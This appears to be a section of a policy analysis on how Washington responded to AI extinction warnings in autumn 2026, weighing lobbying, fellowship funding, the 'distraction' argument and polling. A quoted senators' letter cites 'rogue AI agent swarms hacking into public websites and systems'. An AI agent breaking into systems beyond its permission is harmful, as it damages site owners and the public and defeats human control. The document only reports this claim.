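On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called that week for urgent action.

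Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) contrasted Congress's sudden attention to the threat with years of limited action. No change in lobbying could explain the jump. The catastrophic-risk groups were spending an estimated $600,000 a quarter, and posting on X is free.

Incidents involving AI systems added to the pressure. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill, citing "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" and arguing that Congress could no longer rely on industry-led evaluations. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the letter, a new House caucus on AI, and renewed efforts to pass the kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act.

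Most of the proposals that members took up already existed. The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that advocates keep solutions ready and wait for a crisis that makes officials want one. Lobbying may well have mattered in this way. The AI Policy Network had listed the AI Risk Evaluation Act months earlier, and one of its lobbyists used to work for Blumenthal. This fits Hall and Deardorff's model, but Blumenthal was interested in the subject before the Network existed, and there is no record of who wrote which part of the bill.

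Some members wanted the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe. One senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. But the lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" for existing committee staff to spend time learning the subject in depth.

The attention did not produce a law. Speaker Mike Johnson planned no vote on a broad AI bill before a six-week recess, though the House was due to take up a narrow bill on data centres. President Trump wrote on September 14 that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found little agreement on whether Washington should intervene, let alone how.

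Companies were divided too. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

Trump signed an accord with AI executives fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) noted that calls for tighter limits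 were growing.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. His stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

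Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Much of this falls within catastrophic risk, so the subject makes up a many times larger share of this agenda than of lobbying.

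The Force also plans a system for AI companies to warn the government of hacks and other incidents, and its leaders said they would not tolerate late reports. But participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Events therefore best explain the timing of all this. Companies' influence could plausibly explain its form, since a voluntary accord is close to what several of them wanted. However, Trump had opposed strict AI rules long before September and might have chosen the same thing without hearing from any lobbyist. Lobbying reports also don't have to name the executives who came to the White House.

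### Fellows, experts and the industry's reply

Critics have argued that concern about catastrophe had more influence in Washington than lobbying totals suggest, because its supporters paid for policy advisers instead of lobbyists. Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which selects and places the fellows. Critics cited in the article feared that the fellows would focus officials' attention on speculative dangers and steer them towards licensing rules that suited the leading developers.

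This is a serious objection to using lobbying money as a measure. If fellows cost $100,000 a year each, a dozen would cost $1.2 million, about half of what the catastrophic-risk groups spent on federal lobbying in 2025. A fellow also works in a policymaker's office all day, while a lobbyist may get half an hour there every few months.

Horizon replied that it does not lobby and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. A fellow placed with a senator may spend the year on semiconductor supply or government purchasing. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Neither programme shows how much difference its fellows made.

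The evidence is better for outside experts. Politico also reported that month that RAND, a research organisation, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. RAND said such advice was part of its normal work for policymakers. If RAND's help was important, it probably mattered more than anything the registered catastrophic-risk lobbyists achieved that year. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

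By then the industry had responded with a loose campaign, described in Bordelon's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024), also in Politico. IBM and Meta led it, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict rules would let China take America's lead. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, said colleagues no longer expected an "army of evil robots".

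Lobbying may have caused some of this cooling, but the lawmakers also had other reasons. No disaster had followed the warnings of 2023, and advocates had often failed to describe the danger in concrete terms. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and had little need to depend on IBM for his opinions.

The same people's later actions make a lasting effect look less likely. Lieu sponsored the kill-switch bill, and Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Todd Young, who had told Bordelon that people grew more comfortable as they learned about AI models, introduced the Senate's security bill. The industry's lobbying budgets had not shrunk in the meantime, but the evidence about what AI systems could do had changed. Lieu had asked for such evidence in 2024.

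### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A different objection is that catastrophic risk gets too much attention, and that talk of extinction draws time and money away from dealing with biased software, invasions of privacy and false information. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the premises of this "distraction argument" so that they could test it.

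The first premise in their version is that talking about existential risk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, allows companies to frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They conclude that it does distract from those harms.

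The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that fear of extinction caused it. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they point out that academics, politicians and many others signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives.

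One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies on these risks, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting anyone's motives. The second effect looks more plausible since the accord of September 2026, when the chief executives met the president after a month of warnings about extinction and agreed to police themselves. That does not yet show that any work on privacy or bias was displaced.

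For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments on the public, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

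This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because a committee has a fixed number of days. A headline read once in a survey may also have less effect than years of coverage.

Congress's record doesn't fit the distraction argument well, though. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers both real and AI-generated intimate images, while the AI Risk Evaluation Act was still waiting for a vote in September 2026. Probably the two kinds of bill have not competed much, and a bill against sexual deepfakes simply has fewer opponents. If one kind has crowded out the other, it is easier to argue that bills on present harms have crowded out bills on catastrophic risk.

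### Public support for rules and public fear of extinction

Lobbying shares are an even worse guide to public opinion. Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But respondents may have been thinking of scams, lost jobs or chatbots that harm children, so the survey doesn't show how many support action on catastrophic risk.

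Poll results on the risk of extinction from AI vary. YouGov found in mid-2025 that 43 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, 70 percent agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, which calls reducing the risk a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares that figure with a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, in which only about 40 percent agreed with the same statement.

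The question about priorities is easy to agree with because respondents give up nothing by agreeing. They can also want governments to guard against extinction even if they think it very unlikely, as with nuclear war.

Kestin and Soares also surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93 percent agreed with the statement before it and 96 percent agreed afterwards. These figures don't measure national opinion, because the audience had chosen to attend and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

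People may also agree with a view in a poll without it affecting how they vote. The November 2026 exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it can't show how many voters were thinking of extinction. Voters who contacted members of Congress about AI that autumn were probably raising power lines, water and noise as well as extinction.
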